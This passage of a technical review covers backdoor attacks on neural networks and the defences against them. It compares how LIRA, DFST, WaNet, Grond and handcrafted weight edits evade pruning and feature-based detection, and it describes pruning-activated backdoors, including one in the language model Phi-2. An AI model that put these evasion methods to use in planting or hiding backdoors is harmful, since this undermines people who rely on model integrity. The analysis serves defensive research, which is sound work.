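The last of them trains the model not to assign the target class based on the shortcut alone. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the detoxicants from the first two rounds are mostly colour filters, and those from the third are more complex. The attacker can make the backdoor subtler by giving G more capacity, but training then takes longer.

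Cheng and colleagues say the resulting backdoor moves to higher layers, occupies more neurons and makes each of them behave less unusually. Their measurements support only part of this. In a VGG network trained on traffic signs, the number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, especially in the early layers, and the number from which they could recover a working trigger fell even faster.

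If a backdoor spreads over more neurons, each may change too little to be counted as compromised, so the count can fall even as the backdoor uses more neurons. The count would also fall if the backdoor used fewer neurons. Cheng and colleagues favour the first explanation because the remaining neurons seemed to work only in combination.

The sunset style changes an image much more than LIRA's noise does. An unpoisoned ResNet-32 classified 91.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 58% with the style applied. After poisoning, the same network had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and an attack success rate of 98.5%, measured on 200 images.

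### Matching the features of clean images

An invisible trigger may still clearly change a model's internal features. Doan and colleagues argued in the LIRA paper that the internal difference was also minimal, because Grad-CAM maps of clean and triggered images looked almost the same. Three of the same authors later found evidence against this in their paper on the Wasserstein backdoor. When they trained that attack without its new penalty, a version they call similar to LIRA, the features just before the output layer formed clearly separate clusters for clean and triggered images. Grad-CAM maps show which parts of an image influence the network's prediction, so they can match even when the features differ.

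The Wasserstein backdoor keeps LIRA's classifier objective and its limit on pixel changes, with ε = 0.01, and adds a term to the generator's objective:

L(F(x + g(x)), t) + R(clean features, triggered features).

R is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values must move to become another. For single numbers, it is easy to compute by sorting both sets, pairing their values in order and taking the root mean square of the differences. If a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 on clean images and 2, 4 and 6 on triggered ones, the differences are 1, 2 and 3, and the distance is √(14/3), or about 2.16.

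The features are lists of 512 numbers, for which the exact distance is hard to compute. A common shortcut is to project the lists onto random directions, typically 1,000 to 10,000 of them, and average the one-dimensional distances. Doan and colleagues instead use one direction per class, given by the output layer's weights for that class. On CIFAR-10 this means ten directions, and the penalty in effect compares how clean and triggered images score for each class. It does not penalise differences that affect none of the ten scores.

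Clean and triggered features can't match completely if every triggered image must be assigned to the same class, because only about a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 images belong to that class. The attack can instead make the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images in the target class. Doan and colleagues plotted images that the model had given the same label and found that the clean and triggered groups overlapped once they included the penalty.

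They also used a clustering algorithm to split the features into two groups and scored how well the split separated clean from triggered images. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.979 and the Wasserstein backdoor 0.038, with an attack success rate of 99.8%.

Other attacks of the time used the same combination. *DEFEAT*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), combines triggers that adapt to the image with constraints on the model's internal features. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, by Zhong and colleagues (2022), uses a trigger that changes fewer than 1% of the pixels and forces the features of triggered inputs to mix with those of clean ones.

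### A backdoor that waits for transfer learning

The "latent" in Yao and colleagues' Latent Backdoor attack means dormant. The attack targets transfer learning, in which someone downloads a trained "teacher" network, freezes its early layers and trains the last layers on their own data to produce a "student" network. An ordinary backdoor may not survive this process, because the victim replaces the output layer that contains the attacker's target label.

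Suppose that the teacher recognises celebrities, and the attacker expects a company to adapt it to recognise its employees. The attacker collects a few photographs of one employee and temporarily adds that person as a class. They then search for a patch that makes other people's faces produce features like the employee's at a chosen hidden layer. This search leaves the model's weights alone. Next, the attacker retrains the teacher to minimise

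L(F(x), y) + λ × D(features of the triggered image, recorded features of the employee),

where D is the mean squared difference and λ a constant. Finally, they restore the celebrity output layer, so the published model contains no trace of the employee as a label. When the company adds the employee as a class, its own training completes the backdoor: the frozen layers turn the patch into the employee's features, and the new output layer attaches the employee's name.

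Yao and colleagues use this constraint to match features so that the backdoor survives when the output layer is removed, whereas Doan and colleagues use the Wasserstein penalty to match them so that the backdoor escapes detection. The Wasserstein penalty trains only the trigger generator, while D also changes the model's weights.

With at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded in the student 96.6% of the time for handwritten digits and 100% of the time for traffic signs, faces and irises. Yao and colleagues describe the student's accuracy as comparable to that of a student built from a clean teacher. This is true for three of the tasks, but for faces the accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% with a clean teacher.

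The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of patch. On traffic signs, random patterns had success rates below 20%, even though the attacker trained the model on them in the same way. The attack also worked well only from the last convolutional layer or the first layer after it. Yao and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of features in earlier layers, which often kept the training from converging.

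### How small filters could arise as a side effect

None of these objectives contains a term on the size of a filter's weights. The norms and distances in them measure other things:

| Attack | What the norms or distances measure | Term on weight norms |
|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | Differences between images and between triggers | None |
| WaNet | No such term | None |
| LIRA | Largest change to a pixel | None |
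| DFST | Similarity of images, changes in activation | None |
| Wasserstein backdoor | Largest change to a pixel, distance between features | None |
| Latent Backdoor | Distance between features | None |
| Marksman | Largest change to a pixel, size of the trigger | None |

Any of these attacks can be trained with ordinary weight decay, but it shrinks clean and backdoor weights alike. Xu, Koffas and colleagues distinguish stealth in the input, in the features and in the parameters, and find that most attacks pursue only the first two. An attack can achieve one kind of stealth without achieving another. According to *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), WaNet often changes the image very little but is not uniformly stealthy inside the model.

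Any small backdoor filters in LIRA or DFST would therefore be a side effect. The papers that introduced these attacks did not measure weight norms, so any explanation of how such filters might arise is conjecture.

The size of their triggers suggests that DFST could use much smaller filters than LIRA, although DFST's filters must also distinguish its sunset style from ordinary warm light. A 3×3 filter in the first layer covers 27 values, nine for each colour. If a BadNets patch changes each value by 0.5, the change has a norm of 0.5 × √27, or 2.6. LIRA limits each change to 0.005, so the norm is at most 0.026, and a filter would need weights a hundred times larger to respond as strongly at that position. If the sunset style changes each value by 0.1, the norm is 0.52, twenty times LIRA's maximum.

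LIRA can make up for its faint trigger in two ways. First, the noise covers the whole image, so a filter can respond at all 1,024 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. If those weak responses all added up, the total would be about ten times the response at the one position where a filter covers the whole BadNets patch. Second, the generator searches for changes that already affect the classifier strongly, so the backdoor may be able to reuse clean features instead of requiring large new filters.

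The Wasserstein backdoor searches in the same way. The Latent Backdoor gives some support for the idea, because its optimised patches produced something like the target's features before the attacker changed any weights, and they worked far better than random ones. This shows that a well-chosen trigger makes a backdoor easier to train, but not that the resulting filters are smaller.

The input-aware attack and WaNet more likely produce small filters by spreading the backdoor across many of them. Both attacks train the classifier to reject near-miss triggers, so it has to combine evidence from across the image, and many filters could each contribute to this. Nguyen and Tran suggest that no small group of neurons dominates in WaNet, since pruning inactive neurons did not remove the backdoor and the features of triggered images did not stand out statistically. But spreading evidently does not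 guarantee small filters, because most backdoor filters of both attacks were larger than clean filters of similar importance in the plots by Li, Jiang and Yi.

DFST's test for compromised neurons depends on scale because it compares each rise in activation with the largest activation in the layer. After ReLU rescaling by 0.1, the channel that went from 0.5 to 4 would go from 0.05 to 0.4, a rise of 0.35, which is well below the cut-off of 2. Detoxification would train the model to stop using the original channel but miss the rescaled copy. Over several rounds, this could favour backdoor channels with weak outputs that later layers amplify. In a network with batch normalisation, however, a weak output can come from a small scale factor γ, so the filter itself may have any magnitude.

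## Whether these attacks really produce small filters

LIRA and DFST could leave small backdoor filters as a side effect of their training, but only measuring the filters can show whether they do, and nobody appears to have published such measurements. The claim that they do rests on one sentence in a 2024 paper and on conflicting tests of how well various defences remove the two backdoors.

### One sentence and two explanations

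Li, Jiang and Yi make the claim while explaining a step in their defence, MNP. They had found that its weight penalty, which discourages large filters, could not fully remove the backdoors of LIRA and DFST. They write that the backdoor filters from these attacks "may have smaller magnitudes, making it difficult to distinguish them from redundant ...". They therefore added a step that first shrinks the weights used for clean images. In the next sentence they drop the "may" and write that the new step exposes "the low-magnitude backdoor filters".

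They do not say what these filters are smaller than. A filter could be smaller than those of a BadNets model and still be large for its layer, but to look redundant it would have to be among the smallest in that layer.

The paper reports no filter norms for LIRA or DFST, and no success rates for the weight penalty on its own. Its plots of filter norms cover BadNets, Trojan, Blended, a clean-label attack, Input-aware and WaNet. Li, Jiang and Yi also built a detector that measures the correlation between filter norm and change in clean loss across a whole model. It could have revealed something about LIRA and DFST, but they tested it only on the same six attacks.

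In an appendix, they give a different reason for the same extra step. They write that backdoor filters stand out by their norms in strongly regularised models, but less so if regularisation was weak or training stopped early, and then the weight penalty is not enough. This passage doesn't mention LIRA or DFST.

The two explanations differ over which filters cause the problem. If the backdoor filters are small, the weight penalty has little effect on them. If regularisation was weak, the problem is useless filters that weight decay has not yet shrunk. Many of these may be as large as the backdoor filters, and MNP could use up its quota of 30 pruned filters on them. Training the same LIRA model for longer with stronger weight decay would help to separate the explanations. The useless filters would shrink, and if they were the problem, the weight penalty should start to work.

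### How LIRA and DFST fared against pruning

Li, Jiang and Yi compared MNP with other defences on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 10% and 500 clean images for the defender. Four of these defences prune filters. One is Fine-Pruning, which left most of both backdoors in place. The others are CLP, ANP and RNP. ANP, the method of Wu and Wang, looks for neurons whose disturbance does most damage on clean images. RNP makes the model unlearn the clean task and then recover it, which exposes the backdoor filters. The attack success rates (ASR) for these three were:

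| Attack | No defence | CLP | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | 97.78% | 60.56% | 21.25% | 18.62% |
| DFST | 100% | 58.82% | 19.80% | 25.67% |
| Feature collision | 100% | 65.87% | 77.42% | 1.55% |
| Average of the other seven | 99.50% | 4.13% | 3.51% | 1.70% |

The averages here are calculated from the individual results because some printed averages do not match them. For RNP over all ten attacks, the printed average is 7.60%, but the individual results average 5.77%.

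LIRA and DFST were clearly harder to remove than most attacks. But feature collision, which uses correctly labelled images with misleading internal features, survived CLP and ANP even better, and Li, Jiang and Yi don't suggest that it has small filters. The LIRA model was also hard to repair by almost any method, including those that don't use weight size. I-BAU, which searches for image changes that mislead the model and trains it to withstand them, left an ASR of 57.09%. NAD, which trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, left 30.15%.

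CLP reduced clean accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for LIRA and 8.1 for DFST, compared with 0.9 to 3.4 points for the seven easier attacks. It had therefore pruned channels that the model needed for clean images, yet the backdoors still worked more than half the time. This suggests that much of each backdoor was in channels without extreme Lipschitz bounds, but it doesn't show that those channels were small. At its usual cut-off, CLP keeps even a large channel whose Lipschitz bound is two standard deviations above its layer's average.

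All this evidence comes from one dataset and one network. Li, Jiang and Yi left both attacks out of their ImageNet tests, explaining that some attacks were difficult to reproduce on larger images.

### A second study of DFST

Xu, Koffas and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DFST, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and got very different results:

| Defence | ASR in Li, Jiang and Yi | ASR in Xu, Koffas and colleagues |
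|---|---|---|
| CLP | 58.82% | 3.53% |
| ANP | 19.80% | 3.72% |
| RNP | 25.67% | 12.68% |
| I-BAU | 26.84% | 19.11% |
| Fine-Pruning | 80.76% | 93.84% |
| FT-SAM | Not tested | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Not tested | 2.07% |

CLP's success is stronger evidence about weights than its failure, which is consistent with backdoor channels that are small, average or moderately large. If CLP removes a backdoor without damaging the whole network, the channels it pruned must have mattered to the backdoor, and CLP prunes only channels with unusually high bounds. Pruning this DFST model lowered clean accuracy by only 2.8 points, so at least part of the backdoor very probably ran through channels with unusually large weights. Those weights include the batch-normalisation scale, so the raw filters could still have been small.

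The 0.00% after FT-SAM is weaker evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning on 500 clean images also almost removed the backdoor. Fine-Pruning left it nearly intact, even though it also fine-tunes the model and had 2,500 images. Filter norms don't obviously explain this difference.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues conclude from trigger-activated change (TAC) that existing attacks leave a few prominent backdoor neurons. They also found that, of the 512 neurons they examined in a late layer, FT-SAM changed the weights of a few far more than the rest. But neither TAC nor a change in weights measures a filter's norm. These analyses also cover only ten of their twelve attacks, so DFST may not be included, and they did not test LIRA.

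### Why the two studies might disagree

The lower poisoning rate is an unlikely reason. Li, Jiang and Yi found that backdoor neurons blend in better when the rate is very low, so halving it should have made DFST harder to remove, if anything. Tests by Abad and colleagues suggest that the effect of the poisoning rate varies widely between defences. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and networks, the ASR after I-BAU was 24.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 26.2% at 20%. With Metasift, a defence applied before training, the ASR rose from 8.3% to 68.3% between the same two rates.

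Regularisation doesn't explain the difference either. Both groups list 200 passes over the data and a weight decay of 0.0005, but Li, Jiang and Yi started with a learning rate of 0.1 and Xu, Koffas and colleagues with 0.01. Each step of weight decay is proportional to the learning rate, so if the batch sizes were equal and the learning rate fell tenfold at each scheduled drop, weight decay was about ten times stronger over the whole run in the earlier study. The later models should have had a weaker link between norm and importance, which ought to hinder a defence based on weights, but CLP did much better on them.

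Tuning should also have favoured the earlier study, because Li, Jiang and Yi adjusted each defence to get its best performance against different attacks, while Xu, Koffas and colleagues mostly kept the default settings.

However, the listed training settings may not apply to DFST. In both studies, the DFST model had the highest clean accuracy of any attacked model, at 95.50% and 95.23%, compared with 92.43% and 93.13% for the BadNets models. A backdoor is unlikely to improve a classifier by two or three points, so both groups may have trained DFST with separate code and different settings.

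That makes the implementation of the attack a more likely cause. With fewer rounds of detoxification, DFST's backdoor should rely on cruder features and more obvious neurons. Neither group reports the number of rounds. Two models trained with different numbers of rounds could both have 95% clean accuracy and 100% ASR, so the usual measures wouldn't reveal the difference.

Chance may also have contributed, since both groups give a single figure for each pair of attack and defence. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied a lot for more than half of them. They did not test CLP, but its fixed cut-off could make its results vary too. If an important backdoor channel is just above the cut-off in one training run and just below it in another, CLP removes it only in the first run.

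### Other tests of LIRA and DFST

Results for LIRA vary as much as those for DFST. *UNIT* (2024) and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also test LIRA on CIFAR-10. The table gives the remaining ASR, with a dash where the main results do not include a value.

| Study | ANP | RNP | I-BAU | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Jiang and Yi | 21.25% | 18.62% | 57.09% | 90.52% | 97.30% |
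| *UNIT* | 47.91% | – | 12.65% | 14.76% | 1.17% |
| *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* | 6.34% | 11.83% | 8.51% | – | – |

Neural Cleanse failed almost completely in one study but succeeded almost completely in another. Part of the gap may be due to the number of clean images the defences had, which was 2,500 in *UNIT*, five times as many as in the tests by Li, Jiang and Yi. But ANP did worse with the extra images.

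In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, every defence in the main comparison cut LIRA's ASR below 12%. ANP and FT-SAM did about as well on LIRA as on BadNets, which uses a fixed patch. ANP left 6.34% for LIRA and 6.87% for BadNets, and FT-SAM left 3.93% and 3.74%. RNP and I-BAU did worse on LIRA. RNP left 11.83%, compared with 2.75% for BadNets, and I-BAU left 8.51%, compared with 2.84%. FT-SAM can also work on small filters, so its success does not show that LIRA's are large. The results do show that LIRA's resistance to repair isn't a fixed property of the attack. Neither paper tested CLP on LIRA, so they have no figure to compare with the 60.56% found by Li, Jiang and Yi.

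For DFST, the other ANP results fall between those of the two conflicting studies or close to those of the earlier one. The averages over fourteen attacks in *UNIT* imply that ANP left DFST with an ASR of about 20%, which nearly matches the figure from Li, Jiang and Yi. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* includes a "deep feature space attack", which is very probably DFST. Its ASR was 11.95% after ANP, 10.36% after FT-SAM and 9.48% after RNP. The RNP figure is lower than in either of the conflicting studies.

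The defence in *UNIT* caps each neuron's activation. The cap starts four standard deviations above the neuron's average on clean images, and the defence then lowers it as far as it can without losing more than about two points of clean accuracy. This cut LIRA's ASR from 100% to 0.58%, so the LIRA backdoor evidently depended on some channels responding more strongly than they usually do to clean images.

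With every ceiling set at 3.5 standard deviations above the neuron's average, DFST still had an ASR of about 20%. Lowering every ceiling to 1.5 reduced the ASR to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Setting each neuron's ceiling separately gave an ASR of 4.0% and a clean accuracy of 91.6%. Apparently, some of the neurons the backdoor relied on had only modest excess activity. That fits a backdoor spread over many neurons, but a filter of any norm can produce such activations, depending on its batch-normalisation scale and its inputs.

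### Surviving a defence with large filters

A backdoor can survive pruning even when its filters are large. Zhu and colleagues found that weight norm and TAC were correlated for attacks including Blended and Trojan, which uses a visible patch designed to excite chosen neurons. Yet after they applied ANP to models with these backdoors, the ASR was still 84.82% for Trojan and 57.38% for Blended. They suggest that ANP is unstable because the best pruning threshold differs between attacks. Li, Jiang and Yi tuned their defences and got 1.31% and 0.90% for the same two attacks.

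The plots come from models with a 5% poisoning rate and the ANP results from models with a 10% rate, so they do not describe exactly the same filters. Still, an ASR of 20% after ANP, as with LIRA and DFST, is clearly not evidence of small filters by itself.

Hybrid filters could also explain the results for LIRA, whose learned trigger may reuse filters from the clean task. Removing the backdoor would then reduce clean accuracy, consistent with the LIRA model's losses of 10.8 points under CLP and 7.0 points under ANP. But a defence that couldn't find small backdoor filters, and pruned useful clean ones instead, would produce the same losses.

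### Input-aware and WaNet

Zhu and colleagues measured both Input-aware and WaNet directly, as did Li, Jiang and Yi, and both sets of plots link the backdoor to larger norms.

Pruning results on CIFAR-10 agree with the plots. After CLP, ANP or RNP, the highest ASR for either attack was 8.89% in tests by Li, Jiang and Yi and 3.17% in tests by Xu, Koffas and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues found similar ASRs after ANP, 11.10% for Input-aware and 1.54% for WaNet. If WaNet's backdoor filters were small, it would also be surprising that MNP's weight penalty alone succeeded against the attack.

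Xu, Koffas and colleagues also examined the features that reach the final layer. They trained a mask to keep the features that support the correct answer on clean images, then measured the loss from the remaining features. For both attacks, this loss was much higher than the loss from the benign features, and they interpret this as a sign of prominent backdoor features. They observe that attacks with such features are easier to remove. This analysis concerns activations rather than weights, but it supports the same conclusion.

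The results are less clear on other data. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, CLP left an ASR of 18.14% for WaNet and 14.63% for Input-aware. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, Li, Jiang and Yi found that it left 21.56% for WaNet. CLP failed against both attacks in the ImageNet200 tests with a newer architecture. WaNet may produce large filters on CIFAR-10 and small ones on ImageNet200, since norms depend on the network and its training, but a badly chosen cut-off would explain CLP's failure equally well.

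### The evidence for each attack

Anyone who has already trained LIRA and DFST models could measure their filter norms with little extra work. They would know the trigger, so they could find the filters that respond to it and compare those filters' norms with the norms of other filters in the same layer. They would need to make this comparison with and without the batch-normalisation scale, and over several training runs. They would also need to prune filters in groups, in case many of them share the backdoor.

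| Attack | Evidence on the norms of its backdoor filters | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| LIRA | No published norms. The backdoor survived CLP in one study, and results for ANP range from 6% to 48%. | Weak evidence that the filters are not outliers, and very weak evidence that they are small |
| DFST | No published norms. CLP left an ASR of 59% in one study and 4% in another. | Conflicting, with fairly good evidence of large combined weights in one model |
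| Input-aware | Norm plots from two groups link the backdoor to larger filters. CLP works on CIFAR-10 but fails on ImageNet200. | Fairly strong evidence of large filters on CIFAR-10, and unclear elsewhere |
| WaNet | Norm plots from two groups link the backdoor to larger filters, and a weight penalty alone removes it. CLP works on CIFAR-10 but fails on ImageNet200. | Fairly strong evidence of large filters on CIFAR-10, and unclear elsewhere |

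## Attacks that limit backdoor weights on purpose

Some attackers deliberately control where a backdoor's weights sit or how large they grow to get past a defence, which the designers of LIRA and DFST did not do. These attacks show that a weight norm may reveal little when a model's supplier has planned for the test. They also show that a backdoor filter can escape notice if it is typical of its layer, even if it isn't small.

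### Sharing neurons with the clean task

In an early example, Liu and colleagues designed an attack against the pruning half of their own Fine-Pruning defence. Pruning removes the channels that clean images activate least, so the attacker removes those channels first and trains the smaller network on poisoned data. This forces the backdoor into channels that the clean task also uses. The attacker then restores the removed channels with lower biases, which keep them inactive. The defender prunes these channels instead of the ones that carry the backdoor, so the backdoor keeps working.

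On a network that recognises spoken digits, pruning could still cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 13%, but the loss of clean accuracy rose from 4% to 55%. On a face-recognition network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the backdoor failed.

Fine-tuning after pruning reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 0% for faces, from 78% to 0% for digits and from 90% to 37% for the untargeted attack on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that clean inputs activate the shared channels, so training on those inputs changes the weights the backdoor relies on.

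This attack controls activity but not weight size. The decoys have the weights they would have in a network trained without the attack. The backdoor is in hybrid filters, which a weight penalty like MNP's tends to keep even when they are large.

### Editing weights by hand

Hong and colleagues insert a backdoor without poisoned training, by editing a small share of the weights in a trained model so that the trigger activates a chain of neurons leading to the target class. No edited weight may exceed the largest weight already in its layer. Across four datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

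Hong and colleagues looked for visible traces by comparing the weights of clean, poisoned and handcrafted versions of a small fully connected network. In all three, the weights in each layer closely followed a normal distribution. But they compared individual weights, and a filter can have a very large norm even if none of its weights is unusual. For example, in a layer where a typical weight is 0.02 and the largest is 0.1, a filter with 576 weights normally has a norm of about 0.48, but its norm would be 2.4 if every weight were 0.1.

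The handcrafted attack largely avoids this problem by editing only a filter's weights for one input channel. Setting nine weights to 0.1 in an otherwise ordinary filter raises its norm from 0.48 to 0.56, which would hardly stand out.

The backdoors also survived simple attempts to remove them. Hong and colleagues added random noise to the weights until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%, and the ASR was still at least 98%. When they capped large weights until accuracy had dropped by the same amount, the ASR was still 86% or more. After Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 81% and 90%, somewhat lower than for ordinary poisoned models, so editing weights by hand did not always make a backdoor harder to remove.

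For deeper networks such as ResNet-18, the attacker optimises the trigger and edits only the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions. Every convolutional filter keeps the norm it had in the clean model, so a defender who searches the filters will find no sign of the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues conclude that no defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, but that for any single backdoored network, some defence can detect the backdoor. They argue by analogy with finding malicious code in a compiled program, whereas work from 2026 offers proofs for certain kinds of network.

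### How Grond limits its weights

Grond, by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, is the clearest example of an attack that limits the weights of convolutional filters during training. It combines a carefully chosen trigger with a limit on outlying channels.

The trigger is static, meaning that the attacker adds the same faint pattern to each image they alter. The attacker uses a separate, clean model to find the pattern that best pushes images of all kinds towards the target class, changing no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. During poisoning, the attacker adds the pattern only to training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. With birds as the target class, a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 means altering 2,500 images, half of the birds in the training set.

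The weight limit borrows CLP's test for outlying Lipschitz bounds. After every pass through the training data, the attacker replaces the weights of channel k if

bound of channel k > average bound in the layer + 3 × standard deviation.

CLP sets any channel above the threshold to zero. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that training did not converge when they did this, so they replace the channel's weights with the average of the layer's weights. Positive and negative weights largely cancel in that average, so the replacement should be much smaller than an ordinary filter. Over the 200 passes, a backdoor that grows in a few strong channels therefore loses them repeatedly, while one that uses many moderate channels stays below the threshold and can keep growing.

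The table shows the ASR remaining after each defence on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Narcissus, the most resistant of the twelve other attacks on average, also poisons only images of the target class.

| Defence | Grond, 5% poisoned | Grond, 0.5% poisoned | Narcissus, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04% | 92.91% | 99.64% |
| CLP | 87.89% | 86.82% | 97.82% |
| FT-SAM | 80.07% | 76.92% | 23.98% |
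| ANP | 94.01% | 84.04% | 49.18% |
| RNP | 85.22% | 84.63% | 94.59% |
| I-BAU | 93.92% | 79.68% | 51.74% |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.73% | 90.96% | 96.54% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.28% | 82.96% | 92.91% |

CLP lowered the clean accuracy of the 5% model by only 0.14 points, which suggests that it found few outlying channels to prune. Grond limits only the raw weights, so the backdoor could have moved its amplification into the batch-normalisation scale. CLP's failure suggests that this did not happen, because CLP would probably then have found the backdoor.

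Grond's filters can still be average or moderately large, because the limit removes only outliers. Xu, Koffas and colleagues say that the attack decreases the weights of backdoor neurons, but they plotted trigger-activated change (TAC) and the weight changes that defences cause rather than filter norms. When they pruned Grond's channels in order of TAC, clean accuracy fell, which indicates that the backdoor shares channels with the clean task. The evidence therefore fits ordinary-looking hybrid filters better than small filters that look redundant.

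### The weight limit and the trigger

To see what the limit contributes, Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained an InceptionNeXt network on CIFAR-10 with the same trigger, with and without it:

| | No defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 96.81% | 96.57% | 2.37% |
| Trigger and weight limit | 96.86% | 96.87% | 92.02% |

The backdoor survived FT-SAM with the limit but almost vanished without it. The limit made no difference against CLP, which failed even when the attack didn't use it. One might expect the opposite, since the limit is built on CLP's own test, but the backdoor apparently never produced the outliers that CLP is designed to detect on this architecture.

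How much the limit helps a backdoor survive FT-SAM also varies with the dataset. On ImageNet200, AdvDoor, which uses the same trigger as Grond but not the limit, still had an ASR of 98.90% after FT-SAM, compared with 95.05% for Grond. Xu, Koffas and colleagues shortened FT-SAM's training on this dataset because the default setting cut clean accuracy to 46.5%, so the defence may have been too weak to show a difference.

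In other tests, the limit protected a backdoor from CLP but not from FT-SAM. When the trigger was a small picture of a car, CLP left an ASR between 71% and 100%, depending on the target class and the labels, while FT-SAM left between 7% and 31%. When the poisoned images were relabelled, CLP left an ASR of 100% and FT-SAM left 0.00% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but the backdoor survived both defences at a rate of 0.5%.

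How well FT-SAM removes Grond also depends on the model's architecture. After FT-SAM, Grond's attack success rate was 24% or less on DenseNet121 but more than 90% on every transformer tested. On transformers, Grond limits attention heads instead of filters.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues also added the weight limit to other attacks and measured how well they survived ANP. BadNets, Blended, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend became clearly harder to remove, but WaNet and Input-aware became only slightly harder. This difference fits the researchers' conjecture that faint triggers need prominent internal features, which a limit on strong channels cannot remove without breaking the backdoor.

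But Grond's trigger is also faint, and Grond resists most defences. The attacker computes the trigger to resemble features of the target class, so the network already responds to it, whereas the network must learn to detect WaNet's arbitrary warp. LIRA's trigger is more like Grond's, because LIRA searches for it while training the classifier. How well a trigger matches existing features may therefore matter more than how faint it is. The comparison is indirect, though, because ANP does not select filters by their norms, and nobody seems to have tried limiting the backdoor weights in LIRA.

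Someone who can only poison the data cannot apply a weight limit. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tried to imitate one by also adding the trigger to some images of the other classes, with their correct labels, so that training would weaken the link between trigger and target:

| Poisoning of other classes, relative to the target class | ASR with no defence | ASR after CLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.09% | 1.97% |
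| 0.01 | 26.83% | 3.87% |
| 0.001 | 68.81% | 4.89% |
| 0.0005 | 90.78% | 5.84% |

None of these backdoors survived CLP. The attack stopped working with more counterexamples, and with fewer it worked but left outlying channels. This result applies only to this way of poisoning the data, since Narcissus and Adap-Blend also work through the training data alone and both survived CLP.

### How small a change to the weights can be

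An attacker who wants to leave little trace would like to know the smallest change to the weights that has the desired effect. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner derive it exactly for changes to a single layer. For one input, the result is simple. If the layer receives a vector z and its output must shift by Δ, the smallest possible change to its weights has norm

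‖Δ‖ / ‖z‖.

If a layer's input z has norm 20 and the output must shift by 1, the weight change needs a norm of only 0.05. Spread evenly over a layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs, that is about 0.0007 per weight, far too little to show up in a norm. The stronger the signal that reaches a layer, the less its weights have to change. This is one reason a trigger that excites existing features can work with small weight changes.

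Planting a backdoor is harder than the task this formula covers, because the backdoor must redirect many triggered images while leaving clean ones alone. The exact result also requires the later layers to be reversible near the input, which ReLU and pooling layers often are not. In a five-layer test network that met this condition, the smallest change ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 depending on the layer. Retraining one layer at a time flipped the network's answer only when the change was larger than the predicted minimum.

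For other networks, Evans and Tanner give a looser condition. Let the margin be the lead of the correct class over the next-highest score. A change to the weights can alter the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 × L × ‖change in weights‖,

where L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the answer is safe.

### Backdoors that pruning activates

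Evans and Tanner apply this condition to an unusual backdoor that stays off in the model as delivered and switches on when the user compresses it. They credit Tian and colleagues with showing in 2021 that pruning can activate such a backdoor. The attacker trains the full model to classify even triggered images correctly, while also training the compressed version to give them the attacker's label.

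In their pruning experiment on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the ASR passed 70% only when about 20% of the weights were gone. They followed one image closely as pruning increased:

| Weights pruned | √2 × L × change in weights | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.55 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10%, the middle value is still below the original margin of 2.55, so pruning cannot have changed the answer. A change becomes possible at 11% and occurs at 17%. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of L, which Evans and Tanner estimate from the model's behaviour close to its original weights, and it covers only one image.

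Whether the backdoor worked depended on the removed weights as a group, even though they were extremely small. Pruning 17% of the network's roughly 11 million weights changed the full set by a norm of only 0.0914, so the removed weights had a typical size of about 0.00007.

Here the small weights cancel the backdoor rather than carry it, so removing them activates it. Even a researcher with the trigger could test the full model and find nothing wrong. In a related experiment, Evans and Tanner changed only the last layer of a ResNet-18, reducing its rank (the number of independent directions in its weights) from 10 to 8. The ASR rose from 10.0%, about what chance would give with ten classes, to 98.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%.

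Pruning 20% of the weights in the language model Phi-2 raised the ASR from 32.0% to 99.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%, a drop that a user would probably notice.

These results weaken the case for pruning small weights as a precaution, because pruning a model prepared this way activates the backdoor. The precaution is safe only if the small weights are either redundant or part of a hidden backdoor. This risk does not necessarily apply to defences such as MNP or CLP, which remove a limited number of whole filters and mostly target large ones. The attacker also has to anticipate the kind of compression. But a defender without the trigger cannot check whether pruning has removed a backdoor or activated one.

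### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

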